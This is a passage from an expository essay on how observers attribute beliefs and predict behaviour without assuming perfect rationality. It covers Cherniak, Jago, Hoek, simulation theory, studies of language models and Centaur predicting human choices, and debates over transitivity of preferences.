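Dennett had doubted that anyone could justify choosing a particular standard of rationality below perfection. Cherniak answered that each agent's psychology determines the standard. The observer needs a theory of which inferences are feasible for the agent and a theory of which beliefs it will have in mind together.

The theory of feasible inferences ranks inferences by difficulty. Most people can quickly infer "if the door is not locked, the alarm is not on" from "if the alarm is on, the door is locked". Fewer will see at once that "there is someone whose vaccination would make everybody safe" implies "if everybody is vaccinated, everybody is safe", though this inference is equally valid. An observer should expect people to make the easier inferences more often. This difference in difficulty explains the different verdicts on Otto, who ignored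 the red light, and Oscar, who would have needed an unproved theorem.

People sometimes miss very easy inferences, so difficulty alone does not explain every lapse. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, explained many of these lapses by distinguishing active beliefs from stored ones. Psychologists of the time estimated that a person could keep about six items, such as unrelated words, in active memory for less than half a minute without repeating them. Everything else was in long-term storage, where beliefs could not combine with one another or affect what the person did.

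Cherniak concluded that we hold people to a stricter standard for active beliefs, the ones they have in mind, than for stored beliefs. Suppose a man is thinking both that he is playing the trumpet and that the landlord will be angry if he does. We would be astonished if he could not conclude that the landlord will be angry. If he believes both things but has only one of them in mind, it is ordinary for him to miss the conclusion. In one of Cherniak's examples, Jones proves that *a* = *b* at one stage of a long derivation and that *b* = *c* at another, then wonders whether *a* = *c*. We don't doubt that Jones believes both results. But if he had both clearly in mind and still denied seeing the answer, we would suspect that he was insincere or had not understood us.

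The arrangement of stored beliefs also matters. In one of Cherniak's examples, Smith wants to see whether a petrol tank is empty, so he holds a lighted match near the opening and looks in. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame, and he doesn't want to die. Cherniak suggested that Smith had filed the match under sources of light and the danger of flames under ways to start a fire. Because he needed light, he searched only the first file. Cherniak explained a missed scientific discovery in the same way. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means that no bacteria are growing there. They seem to have stored the first fact as a tip about contamination and the second as microbiological theory, so they did not consider that moulds might release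 something that stops bacteria from growing.

Dividing memory like this makes a person miss some connections between beliefs, but Cherniak argued that a creature with a large memory has to do it. Searching everything takes too long and searching at random rarely finds what is needed, so related beliefs must be stored together. Searching a compartment that is too large takes almost as long as searching everything, but if the compartments are too small and separate, the person will miss too many connections to count as having a single set of beliefs. Smith's search habits may therefore be good overall, even though they could kill him this time.

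The explanation of Smith's lapse is plausible, but it was given after the event. An observer could have predicted the lapse only by knowing how Smith's memory was arranged, since most people who want light remember that petrol burns. Cherniak's general model is easier to test. It implies that people should correct their contradictions when something brings the conflicting beliefs to mind together. The psychologist W. J. McGuire had reported this and called it the "Socratic effect". He found that merely asking people to state their beliefs on related subjects led them to make those beliefs more consistent.

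These theories answer Dennett's challenge if the aim is prediction. An observer who knows what Smith finds easy and what he is thinking about can form a reasonable expectation of what he will conclude, without setting a minimum level of rationality. But much of the challenge remains if the aim is to say exactly when a creature is too irrational to have beliefs, because making "some but not all" inferences could mean making nearly all or hardly any. Cherniak accepted this vagueness. He thought that no particular inference is required for having beliefs, except possibly a few very obvious ones, and that a vague standard can still be useful. For example, we can warn someone not to sit on an antique chair without knowing exactly how much weight it will bear.

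He also distinguished what an agent must infer to have beliefs from what it ought to infer. The table ranks his standards from the most demanding to the least.

| Standard | Inferences required |
|---|---|
| Deductive closure | Everything that follows from the agent's beliefs |
| Ideal inference | Every sound inference that seems useful to the agent |
| Pragmatic rationality | Every sound, useful inference that is feasible for the agent |
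| Minimal rationality | Some of the feasible and useful ones, and more from active beliefs than from stored ones |
| Assent theory | None |

Pragmatic rationality is the most anyone can reasonably demand. Smith falls short of it at the petrol tank because he missed an inference that was sound, easy and extremely useful. He is still minimally rational because he makes plenty of other inferences.

### Building up instead of revising down

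Jago accepted Dennett's general approach but argued that his method attributes too many beliefs. It implies that a student who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory already believes every theorem, so no proof could surprise anyone. Jago proposed that we should not attribute a belief to agents whose limits prevent them from assenting to it.

Dennett's remedy was to start with perfect rationality and revise downwards. Jago replied that nobody had explained how to measure the revision. He considered a measure from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who graded sentences by how deeply words like "all" and "some" are nested. On this measure, an agent of a given competence would recognise logical truths only up to a certain depth of nesting. But the agent would still recognise every logical truth that contains no such words, however long and complicated. A person's competence also varies between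 fields, so no single level can describe it. A mathematician who has worked on a theorem for months may draw very complicated conclusions about it, yet reason no better than anyone else in other fields.

Another possibility is to remove the beliefs that take the most reasoning to reach, but the observer would then have to know how the agent reached them. Suppose a woman believes that it is Sunday, that the shop is shut, and that if it is Sunday the shop is shut. She may have inferred that the shop is shut from the other two beliefs, or she may have found it shut one Sunday and arrived at the conditional afterwards. Jago pointed out that she could end up with the same set of beliefs either way, so an observer who starts from that set cannot tell how much reasoning ability to take away.

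His repair is to start with very few beliefs and add to them:

1. List what the agent's actions and stated opinions show that it accepts.
2. Add the everyday truths that its experience directly shows it.
3. Choose the rules of inference that agents of this kind use.
4. Add the conclusions that the agent can reach with those rules in a fixed number of steps, written δ.

Suppose a woman sees black clouds and wants to stay dry. She believes that black clouds mean rain and that umbrellas keep people dry. An observer can explain why she takes an umbrella by attributing a few steps of reasoning to her, without assuming that she believes every truth of logic. Jago pictured all the lines of reasoning open to her as a branching tree, which the observer cuts off at depth δ, and called the remaining part a fan. Since a fixed depth would credit her with equal skill in every subject, he added a filter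 that removes off-topic lines of reasoning.

Jago set δ at the smallest number of reasoning steps that explains what the agent did. The observer can use this number to predict only by applying it to something new. If it takes three steps to explain why the woman has an umbrella, the observer can expect her to reach other three-step conclusions about the weather, though this expectation may be wrong.

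The number also depends on what counts as a step. People usually find it harder to reason from "if it is Sunday the shop is shut" and "the shop is open" to "it is not Sunday" than to reason forwards from "it is Sunday" to "the shop is shut". In a draft of the paper, Jago reproduced this difference by leaving the harder rule off the list, so that the agent needs several steps to reach the same conclusion. He acknowledged that this models the difference but does not explain it, because a different list would make the forward inference harder. The observer can use the rules in an artificial agent's program, but somebody has to find out by experiment which inferences are easy for people, as in Cherniak's theory.

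The cut-off also has the odd consequence that, at some depth, the agent will believe that it is Sunday and that if it is Sunday the shop is shut, but not that the shop is shut. Jago compared this to drawing a sharp line in a row of colour patches that shade gradually from red to orange. The line is artificial, but someone with a practical purpose may have to draw it.

### Three puzzles about belief

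In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek looked for a non-arbitrary theory that allows people to miss remote consequences of their beliefs but not immediate ones. He began from logical omniscience, the stronger assumption that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A logically omniscient person would not need a calculator and would know how to solve a scrambled Rubik's cube after one look.

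One puzzle about closure concerns the immediate consequences of a person's beliefs. Suppose Joe believes that a box holds exactly thirteen cartons, with a dozen eggs in each. It follows that there are 156 eggs, but Joe may not have done the multiplication. Anyone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped, however, surely believes that tigers are striped. Logicians call this step "and"-elimination, and it seems to take no effort. Effortless steps, unlike small efforts, never add up to a large effort, so a theory could require people to take every effortless step without requiring them to believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

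Yet on a widely held view of belief, requiring even this one step brings back logical omniscience. On that view, to believe something is to rule out certain ways the world could be, so two statements that rule out the same possibilities express the same belief. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Joe believes that there are thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs.
2. This is true in exactly the same possible situations as "there are thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs, and there are 156 eggs".
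3. The two statements therefore express the same belief, and Joe believes the longer one too.
4. By "and"-elimination, Joe believes that there are 156 eggs.

The same argument works for anything that follows from any belief, since adding a consequence to a statement never changes the situations in which the statement is true. We must therefore accept that Joe knows the total without calculating it, deny that someone who believes an "and" statement believes both halves, or, as Hoek did, deny that equivalent statements always express the same belief.

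Hoek treated a belief as an answer to a particular question. A question divides the possible situations into groups, one for each complete answer. One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger one settles the smaller one. For example, "what month is it?" is part of "what date is it?" Hoek's main rule is that what people believe about a question must match what they believe about its parts. If Ann believes that it is 13 March, she must also believe that it is March. If she is unsure whether it is 13 March or 13 April, she must be unsure about the month. His only other rule excludes beliefs that nothing could make true.

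This blocks the argument about the eggs. Suppose Joe's belief answers the question "are there exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs?" The answer "no" would not settle whether there are 156 eggs, because twelve cartons of thirteen eggs would also contain 156. So the question about 156 eggs is not part of the question about cartons. The longer statement answers a larger question than the shorter one, so the two express different beliefs, and Joe can have one without the other.

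But the solution depends on which question Joe has considered. If he has formed a view about how many cartons there are and how many eggs are in each, every complete answer to that combined question determines the total. According to Hoek's rule, he then already believes that there are 156 eggs, even though he might still want to work out the total on paper. Hoek could reply that forming a view on such a large question is hard, and that Joe has not done so until he knows the total. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an observer would need some other way to tell which questions Joe has considered.

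The puzzle about consistency concerns what Joe will fail to notice. He knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that it is on Wednesday, but he has not put the two together. He sees nothing in his diary and concludes that he is free on Wednesday evening. His beliefs now contradict one another, but he does not believe the single claim that he is free on Wednesday and has to go to a party then. If people always combined all their beliefs into one, any contradiction among them would become a single absurd belief of this kind.

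A common solution is to divide a person's beliefs into separate fragments, each internally consistent. Hoek objected that this would let someone believe in one fragment that the party is on Wednesday and in another that it is not, so an observer who knew about the first belief could not tell whether the person also held the second. On his own account, beliefs must agree wherever the questions they answer overlap, so nobody can believe both that Jack and Jill are over twenty-one and that Jill and Jane are under eighteen, because these beliefs conflict about Jill's age.

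Joe's beliefs pass this test at first because they answer three separate questions: what he has to do on Wednesday, whether he has to go to the party, and when it is. Once he combines the party's date with each of his other two answers, he has contradictory answers to "do I have to go to Sarah's party on Wednesday?" and must give up a belief. Larger circles of beliefs can also be inconsistent without any two beliefs contradicting each other. People can believe that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob taller than Cob, and Cob taller than Hob, provided they have never compared all three at once.

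### Why some inferences are hard

Hoek's remaining puzzle is why some deductions are harder than others. If equivalent statements express the same belief, every valid deduction from a single premise is a case of "and"-elimination, so none should be harder than another. With several premises, the number of steps needed to combine them doesn't explain the difference in difficulty. Arithmetic can be stated in nine axioms, and joining them takes eight steps whether the aim is to prove that the order of multiplication does not matter or to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians centuries to prove.

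On Hoek's account, many deductions consist in applying existing beliefs to a new question. People can fail to do this because they lack a concept the question requires. In his example, King William believes that England can avoid war with France, but he cannot conclude that it can avoid nuclear war with France, because nobody in the eighteenth century could have asked about nuclear war. People can also fail because the question is too big. A visitor who knows several separate routes through a city may be unable to find a shortcut between them, while a friend who has the same information but pictures the whole city sees it at once.

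Or the person may not think of the right question. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In a survey by the psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 86% of participants said there was not enough information to tell, but the answer is yes. If Kate is married, unmarried Jack is looking at her, and if she is unmarried, she is looking at married George.

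Hoek argued that the participants failed because they did not consider separately the possibilities that Kate is married and that she is not. They may have thought it pointless to ask whether she was married, since nobody had told them. The sentence "Either Kate is married or she is not" contains no information about Kate, but it makes the puzzle easy by drawing attention to that question. Hoek believed that all the participants could have considered the two possibilities separately if prompted. One could test this by giving the sentence as a hint to half of a new group.

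He left important parts of the theory unfinished. It has no measure of how hard a question is to take up, and it does not explain how people judge which questions are worth the effort. It also does not yet cover proofs in which someone supposes something for the sake of argument or discovers that an earlier belief was wrong.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

Dennett's starting assumption implies that Joe will notice the clash with Sarah's party immediately and that everyone will solve the puzzle about Kate. The other three accounts allow for failure in both cases, but they differ about what would prevent it.

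Of the three theories, only Cherniak's makes the arrangement of memory central. It predicts that two equally simple inferences will differ in difficulty if people usually recall the premises of one together and those of the other separately. It also implies that a reminder should help Joe even if it tells him nothing new. But the puzzle about Kate is short and all its premises are in front of the reader, so a failure of recall is an unlikely explanation for people's mistakes. Cherniak would have to say that reasoning by cases is hard, which is true but has to come from his theory of feasible inferences, not his account of memory.

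According to Jago's model, when the premises are in view and the topic is fixed, people should reach conclusions that take fewer reasoning steps more reliably than those that take more. Under a time limit, they should first fail to reach the conclusions that take the most steps. The model is therefore best suited to tasks with known rules, such as looking ahead in chess or running a program that applies one rule at a time. It gives no special reason to expect that an uninformative remark such as "either Kate is married or she is not" would greatly change a person's performance.

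On Hoek's account, that kind of remark should help. The account also predicts that some contradictions will survive even when a person can recall each belief, as long as no single question brings those beliefs together. It is less specific about how long any of this will take.

All three accounts are better at describing sound inferences people miss than unsound ones they make. The people who rated "Republican lawyer" as more likely than "lawyer" overlooked a consequence of their beliefs, but they also drew an unsound conclusion. Jago's list of rules could include the averaging that Kahneman and Tversky suspected, but someone would first have to discover that people do it. An observer who knows only which sound inferences are feasible can predict that these people may go wrong, but not which wrong answer they will give.

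## Could we predict people without assuming that they are rational?

The main alternative to assuming that people are rational is to assume that they are like us and make similar errors. Suppose a shopper has £100 in cash and picks up three items priced at £47, £38 and £26, which come to £111. She adds the prices in her head, forgets to carry the 2 from the units column, and gets £91. An observer who assumes ideal rationality will expect her to put something back, while one who knows about her mistake will expect her to go to the till and be surprised by the total.

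### Measuring others against ourselves

Stich proposed a "derationalized" version of Dennett's intentional system, which compares the agent with us rather than with an ideal reasoner. He holds that when we say the shopper believes the total is £91, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would make us say sincerely, "The total is £91." To be similar, the two states must, among other things, lead to similar inferences. Her state leads her to conclude, as ours would, that £100 is enough and that she will get £9 change.

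This explains why familiar mistakes don't puzzle us. Most of us have forgotten to carry a number, so we understand the shopper's error as easily as the wrong change at the lemonade stand. If she had said the total was Tuesday, we would not know what belief to attribute to her. Stich agreed with Dennett that we can't describe someone in terms of beliefs if they are irrational enough, but he thought this was because they have become too unlike us, and we happen to be roughly rational.

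Philosophers of language faced a similar choice. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter knows neither what the speaker's sentences mean nor what the speaker believes, and needs each to work out the other. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity: the interpreter should assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. In 1973 Richard Grandy instead proposed the principle of humanity, by which the interpreter should assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world in much the same way as the interpreter's own.

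In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. A philosopher in the garden, out of Paul's sight, is drinking the only martini at the party. Under a simple version of the principle of charity, we would interpret Paul as talking about the man in the garden, because that makes his remark true. Under the principle of humanity, we would interpret him as wrong about the man in front of him, because anyone could make that mistake and Paul knows nothing about the garden.

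If the shopper says "ninety-one", the principle of charity gives us a reason to look for something that would make her right, such as a £20 voucher. The principle of humanity allows us to conclude that she forgot to carry, if that is the more likely explanation. The two principles differ less in practice than this example suggests, because Davidson allowed for errors that an interpreter can explain.

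Alvin Goldman developed the idea of similarity into simulation theory, a psychological account of how people predict one another. According to this theory, an observer predicts a decision in three steps:

1. Imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires.
2. Let one's own decision-making process run on them, without acting on the result.
3. Attribute the resulting decision to the other person.

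Goldman supported the theory with an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Two travellers share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic, and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time. Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When the experimenters asked who would be more upset, 96% of people said Mr Tees. Both men have missed their flights, so decision theory gives no reason to expect a difference. Goldman thought it more likely that people had imagined being each man than that they all knew a psychological law about missed flights.

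An observer who simulates the shopper by adding the three prices correctly will expect her to put something back, while one who starts from her mistaken total will correctly expect her to go to the till. Simulation is therefore good at predicting what follows from a known mistake, but it predicts the mistake itself only if the observer makes the same one.

### Where similarity gives little guidance

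Some human errors surprise other humans. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers which was the best quality. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left 12%, yet almost all the shoppers denied that position had influenced them. Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that simulation theory has trouble explaining why people fail to foresee results of this kind. Observers have the same sort of mind as the shoppers, so simulating the shoppers' choice should reproduce the bias. Goldman's defenders can answer that imagining the stockings differs from walking along a table and handling them. That may be right, but then simulation cannot predict some human errors.

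Similarity is even less helpful with minds that work differently from ours. Dennett imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that share the beliefs and desires of a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's. Sally's program gets the same results by another method, so its delays and errors may not match Mary's. If Mary sometimes forgets to carry when adding, we can expect Ruth to do so too. Sally might look up sums in a stored table and go wrong only where the table contains a misprint. If we imagined ourselves in Sally's place, we would expect the wrong mistakes. The rationality assumption doesn't help us predict the misprints either, but it at least lets us predict that Sally will probably buy something it wants and can afford.

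Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, also objected to similarity as an account of what belief attributions mean. In their example, a three-year-old hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction in philosophy and realises that his father has beliefs about it that he can't understand. If the child could attribute a belief only by comparing it with a state that would make him say the same thing, this realisation would contradict itself. This is a good objection to defining belief by similarity, but it matters less for prediction, because a child who can't understand his father's beliefs can't use them to predict much.

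### Does simulation bring rationality back in?

Dennett doubted that simulation was a real alternative to having a theory of how people think. In his reply to Stich, he imagined pretending to be a suspension bridge and wondering what he would do when the wind blew. His answer would depend on how much he knew about bridges. Similarly, an observer who imagines being the shopper might just be applying a theory of how she ought to think. Goldman replied that the cases differ because people have a decision-making process similar to the shopper's, and they can run it without having any theory of how it works.

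Goldman is right that the observer need not believe anyone is rational, but the observer's own reasoning still affects the prediction. An observer who works out the shopper's sum is usually trying to get it right, often with more time and fewer distractions than she has, and so tends to expect her to reach the correct total. Simulation will then predict too few errors, just as the assumption of ideal rationality does. The observer can correct for this by remembering how often people get sums wrong in a noisy shop, but this correction relies on a generalisation about people rather than on simulation.

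### Does attributing beliefs require a norm of rationality?

Fodor and Lepore thought that such generalisations could be enough by themselves. Dennett had argued that prediction depends on assuming sound inference, but they replied that the observer needs only a reliable connection between mental states and behaviour, whether or not it is rational. For example, we can predict that a certain chess player will fall for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, without knowing what is wrong with the player's planning. Knowing people's beliefs would still help us to predict what they do even if they drew a simple conclusion from those beliefs only, say, 87% of the time.

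Fodor and Lepore explained ordinary successes in the same way. We expect tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy intends to deliver it and people reliably do what they intend. We may never have asked whether delivering it is his best option. They suggested that we usually bring in rationality later, when we wonder why he is so reliable.

Datteri sets out such predictions as explicit rules for a robot. One rule might be that a robot that believes "it is Friday" and "if it is Friday, it is laundry day" will come to believe "it is laundry day". This inference is valid, but an observer who thought it was a fallacy would make the same prediction from the rule. The observer could also use a rule that describes an actual fallacy, in which the robot infers "it is Friday" from "it is laundry day" and "if it is Friday, it is laundry day". Datteri suggests that predicting from beliefs and desires in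 this way may be a separate stance, a "mentalistic design stance".

Dub's chapter on the history of the rationality assumption, in *Content and consciousness revisited* (2015), traced the assumption to two older arguments and rejected both. One, from Quine, is that without a requirement of rationality, too many interpretations fit what a person does. A man standing under a tree in the rain may want to stay dry, or he may want to get wet and irrationally stay where he is. Dub answered that the first interpretation is already better by ordinary scientific standards, because it predicts more. If the man wants to stay dry, he will probably accept an umbrella, but we can predict almost nothing about what he will do next from the other interpretation. By the same standards, if someone's errors follow a pattern, a theory that includes the errors is better. On this view, we can discover how rational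 people are, as physicists discovered the charge of the electron, without assuming it in advance.

The other argument, which Dub traced to Gilbert Ryle and his followers, is that a state with no tendency to make someone leave would not count as an intention to leave, because of what the word "intention" means. Dub replied that scientists often revise everyday terms. He compared asking whether an irrational intention is really an intention to asking whether a wrap is a sandwich.

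Interpretationists, who hold that having a belief depends on being interpretable as having it, can reply that Datteri's rules already rely on some rationality. Before using them, the observer must decide that one of the robot's states means "if it is Friday, it is laundry day". If the robot always made the fallacious inference with this state and never the valid one, the observer could take the state to mean "if it is laundry day, it is Friday", and on that reading the robot would be reasoning correctly. Likewise, if the shopper never carried in any sum, we might wonder whether she was trying to add. We can call her result a mistake in addition because she wants to know what she owes, is surprised at the till, and accepts the correction.

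The reply shows that we can tell what someone believes only if a fair amount of their behaviour is sensible. It doesn't show that their behaviour must be close to ideally rational, or that we must assume rationality again for every prediction. Once we know what the shopper believes and how she tends to go wrong, we can predict her mistakes.

### What observers expect of other people

To test what people assume when they interpret someone else's choices, the psychologist Alan Jern and his colleagues showed participants 47 choices that another person had made between groups of sweets. The participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet when the alternative was two others is better evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. The participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 (1 would be perfect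 agreement) with those of a model based on the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more. When the choices were between electric shocks, the correlation was at least 0.90.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to five language models from 2024. When they had GPT-4o reason step by step, its rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks.

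They also tested how well the models predicted people's choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems that had each been answered by at least 15 people. The rational choice was the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choice, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. The predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices. Part of the gap may come from comparing the model's single prediction for each problem with the share of people who chose each gamble, but the results were similar when Liu and colleagues asked the models to estimate that share. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to people's actual choices.

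Liu and colleagues collected no human predictions about the gambles, so their experiment doesn't show that people would overestimate one another's rationality in the same way. They cite a study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich that compared people's choices with their predictions of others' choices. People expected others to avoid risk where they avoided it themselves and to seek it where they sought it, but less strongly in both cases. Observers seem to expect others to lean the same way as themselves but to be closer to the rational answer. The task with sweets can't show whether observers assume that others are similar to them or that others are rational, because choosing a favourite sweet is so easy that both assumptions lead to the same expectation.

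Being similar to the people one is predicting does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of digital health programmes, human raters predicted the behaviour of people described in short scenarios. Their predictions differed from real behaviour, and language models did about as well. Some raters said they needed to know more about the people.

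A language model playing a person is a kind of simulator, but its choices may depend on the circumstances for different reasons than a person's do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. Like people, all of them chose the premium product more often when the purchase sounded like a treat than when it sounded routine. In people, such a cue makes quality matter more and price matter less. Only 26% of the model and cue combinations they could analyse showed both changes.

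### Predictors trained on human choices

Another way to avoid assuming rationality is to learn from a large record of what people have chosen. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with a model called Centaur. Their dataset, Psych-101, describes 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language and contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They started with the language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained a small number of added parameters on the responses of 90% of the participants. They then tested the model on the other 10% and on experiments not in the training data.

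The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the response a person actually made, converted from the logarithmic scores that Binz and colleagues report. The rows are not directly comparable because some experiments allow more responses than others.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
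| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice between three sources of reward | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 19% | 15% | not tested |

In the new story, magic carpets replaced spaceships. The training data included similar tasks with two sources of reward and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur predicted new people better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of those of an artificial player with matched statistics. The human participants in the original study had also predicted people better than the artificial player, which supports the view that our own methods of prediction are suited to minds like ours.

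Critics have mainly questioned whether Centaur understands the tasks or resembles a human mind. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* tested the model with the task instructions removed, with only the record of choices left, or with misleading instructions. Centaur often still outperformed the psychological models, though people could not have done the tasks without the missing information. It had probably picked up patterns in the responses, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits, and respond faster, than any human. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that it behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

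These are serious objections to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. They matter less if the aim is only prediction, because a forecast based on someone's habit of repeating choices can still be right. But such a forecast may fail when circumstances change and the person has a reason to break the habit.

The rational answer can still be useful when data on human choices are available. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a language model trained on expected-value calculations instead of human choices. The researchers used the model's internal representations to predict what people chose. These predictions were most accurate when the probabilities and amounts in the training calculations occurred about as often as they do in real life. The researchers hypothesize that people depart from rational choice mainly because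 they make errors in such calculations. If that is right, an observer could start from the rational calculation and add the errors people are likely to make, such as forgetting to carry a digit, as the shopper did.

Centaur predicts responses without having to attribute beliefs or desires to anyone, so prediction can do without the rationality assumption when there are enough data. A shop with records of a million baskets could similarly estimate how many customers will reach the till without enough money. The data need not come from exactly the same task, since Centaur also succeeded on new experiments, but these were all psychology experiments, like those in its training data. If the shop suddenly stopped taking cash and had no record of how customers respond to such a change, an observer who knew that a shopper wanted her groceries and had a bank card at home could still predict that she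 would ask the shop to hold her basket while she fetched the card. The observer would make that prediction without records of similar cases, by assuming that she will act sensibly on what she wants and knows.

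## Does calling an agent rational rule out any behaviour?

Suppose the observer expects the shopper to fetch her bank card, but she puts down her basket and takes a bus to the seaside. The observer can still call her rational by saying that she wanted a day at the beach more than she wanted groceries, or that she believed she had left her card there. The charge of emptiness applies here again, because an observer who chooses the beliefs and desires afterwards can make any act count as rational.

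The charge that calling an agent rational rules out no behaviour has a simple proof. Suppose that an agent never makes a mistake in pursuing its goals, so that the observer may vary only its beliefs and desires. (Letting its errors vary as well makes the problem worse.) The observer lists what the agent does in each situation, then writes a reward function that gives 1 to that act and 0 to every other. The agent gets the highest possible reward, whatever is on the list. A woman who walks to work on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones scores 1 every day, and a woman who walked only in the rain would also score 1 every day under a reward function written for her. But the reward function only copies the list, so if the list doesn't cover snow, the observer can't use the function to predict how either woman will get to work in the snow.

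### Can a pattern of choices be irrational?

David Hume held that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without going against reason. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome called anyone who thinks that no single preference can be irrational a "Humean". An extreme Humean stops there, while a moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational in combination, for example if someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theory usually requires preferences to be transitive, which rules out such cycles. This seems to answer the charge that calling an agent rational rules out no behaviour, because three choices can show that an agent is irrational even if one can't.

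Broome's example of Maurice shows why this answer is incomplete. As Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells it, Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem to form a circle. But Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, whereas turning down Rome has no such drawback. He therefore sees four options, which he can rank from best to worst without any circle:

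1. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome
2. Going to Rome
3. Going mountaineering
4. Staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering

Anyone can redescribe their options this way, whatever they choose. Maurice made three choices, each between two options. If we describe every option partly by what else was on offer, he had six different options, and each appeared in only one choice. Preferences can form a circle only if the same option appears in more than one choice, so on this description nobody could violate transitivity. Broome concluded that transitivity is an empty requirement unless something limits which differences make options distinct.

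Some differences clearly should count. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices also seem to form a circle, but only because the description leaves out what remains for the host, which the guest cares about.

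Broome suggested two limits. We could treat options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could distinguish options as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between them unless the difference makes a preference rational. Both limits require judging what it is rational to care about, which a Humean refuses to do. Broome concluded that nobody can consistently be a moderate Humean.

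Mamou disagreed. He argued that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and that finding this description requires a separate theory. The limit then depends on what Maurice actually cares about, so nobody has to decide what he ought to care about. This is enough for prediction, provided the observer has some evidence of what Maurice cares about besides the choices to be explained.

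The philosopher James Dreier proposed getting this evidence from a thought experiment. We could ask Maurice whether he would prefer "staying at home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering, though nobody could ever offer him that choice. If he would, he does care about what he is turning down. Mamou objected that the answer doesn't always reveal the relevant concern. His character Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But being in Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home instead. Dreier's question is about home and mountaineering, so her answer would not reveal her homesickness.

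Changing the circumstances would distinguish the two more reliably. If a friend offers the mountaineering trip in private, Maurice has no reputation to protect and should stay at home, while Mauricette should still go. If Maurice goes too, his explanation was wrong. An observer who had only labelled each option with its alternative could not have made this prediction.

Another way to tell a mistake from an unmentioned desire is to show people their inconsistencies. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people whether they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow various rules, including transitivity. The participants then made their choices and were shown any that conflicted with the rules they had accepted. They could change the choice, give up the rule, or leave the conflict unresolved. For comparison, the experimenters included rules that demanded the opposite of the usual ones.

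Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the results rule by rule. People were more likely to correct their choices to fit transitivity than to fit its opposite. The same was true of the rule that adding or removing an option one would not choose should make no difference, but not of the other four rules. Someone who sees that their choices are circular and wants to change them has probably made a mistake, whereas we would expect Maurice to keep his choices and explain them.

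### Fixing beliefs and desires in advance

The seaside story was too easy to tell because nothing limited the beliefs and desires the observer could assign to the shopper. Dennett's rules limit beliefs by tying them to what the agent could have perceived. If the shopper put her card in a kitchen drawer that morning, the observer can't suppose she thought it was at the beach without explaining how she came to think so. Requiring desires to stay the same from one occasion to the next limits them too. If she cares more about the beach than about groceries, she should also go there on other days when she has to choose between them.

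The observer has to limit both the beliefs and the desires they attribute to the shopper, because if only one is fixed, an odd enough choice of the other can make any act look rational. The observer also has to make the prediction before the shopper acts. Otherwise the observer can search through all the reasonable beliefs and desires until one pair fits.

Requiring stable desires still allows for changes that the observer can predict in advance. Someone who has just eaten lunch doesn't want another one, and will be hungry again by evening. But if the observer can explain any failed prediction by saying that the person's desires changed, the rationality assumption again rules out no behaviour.

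### A test with bread and milk

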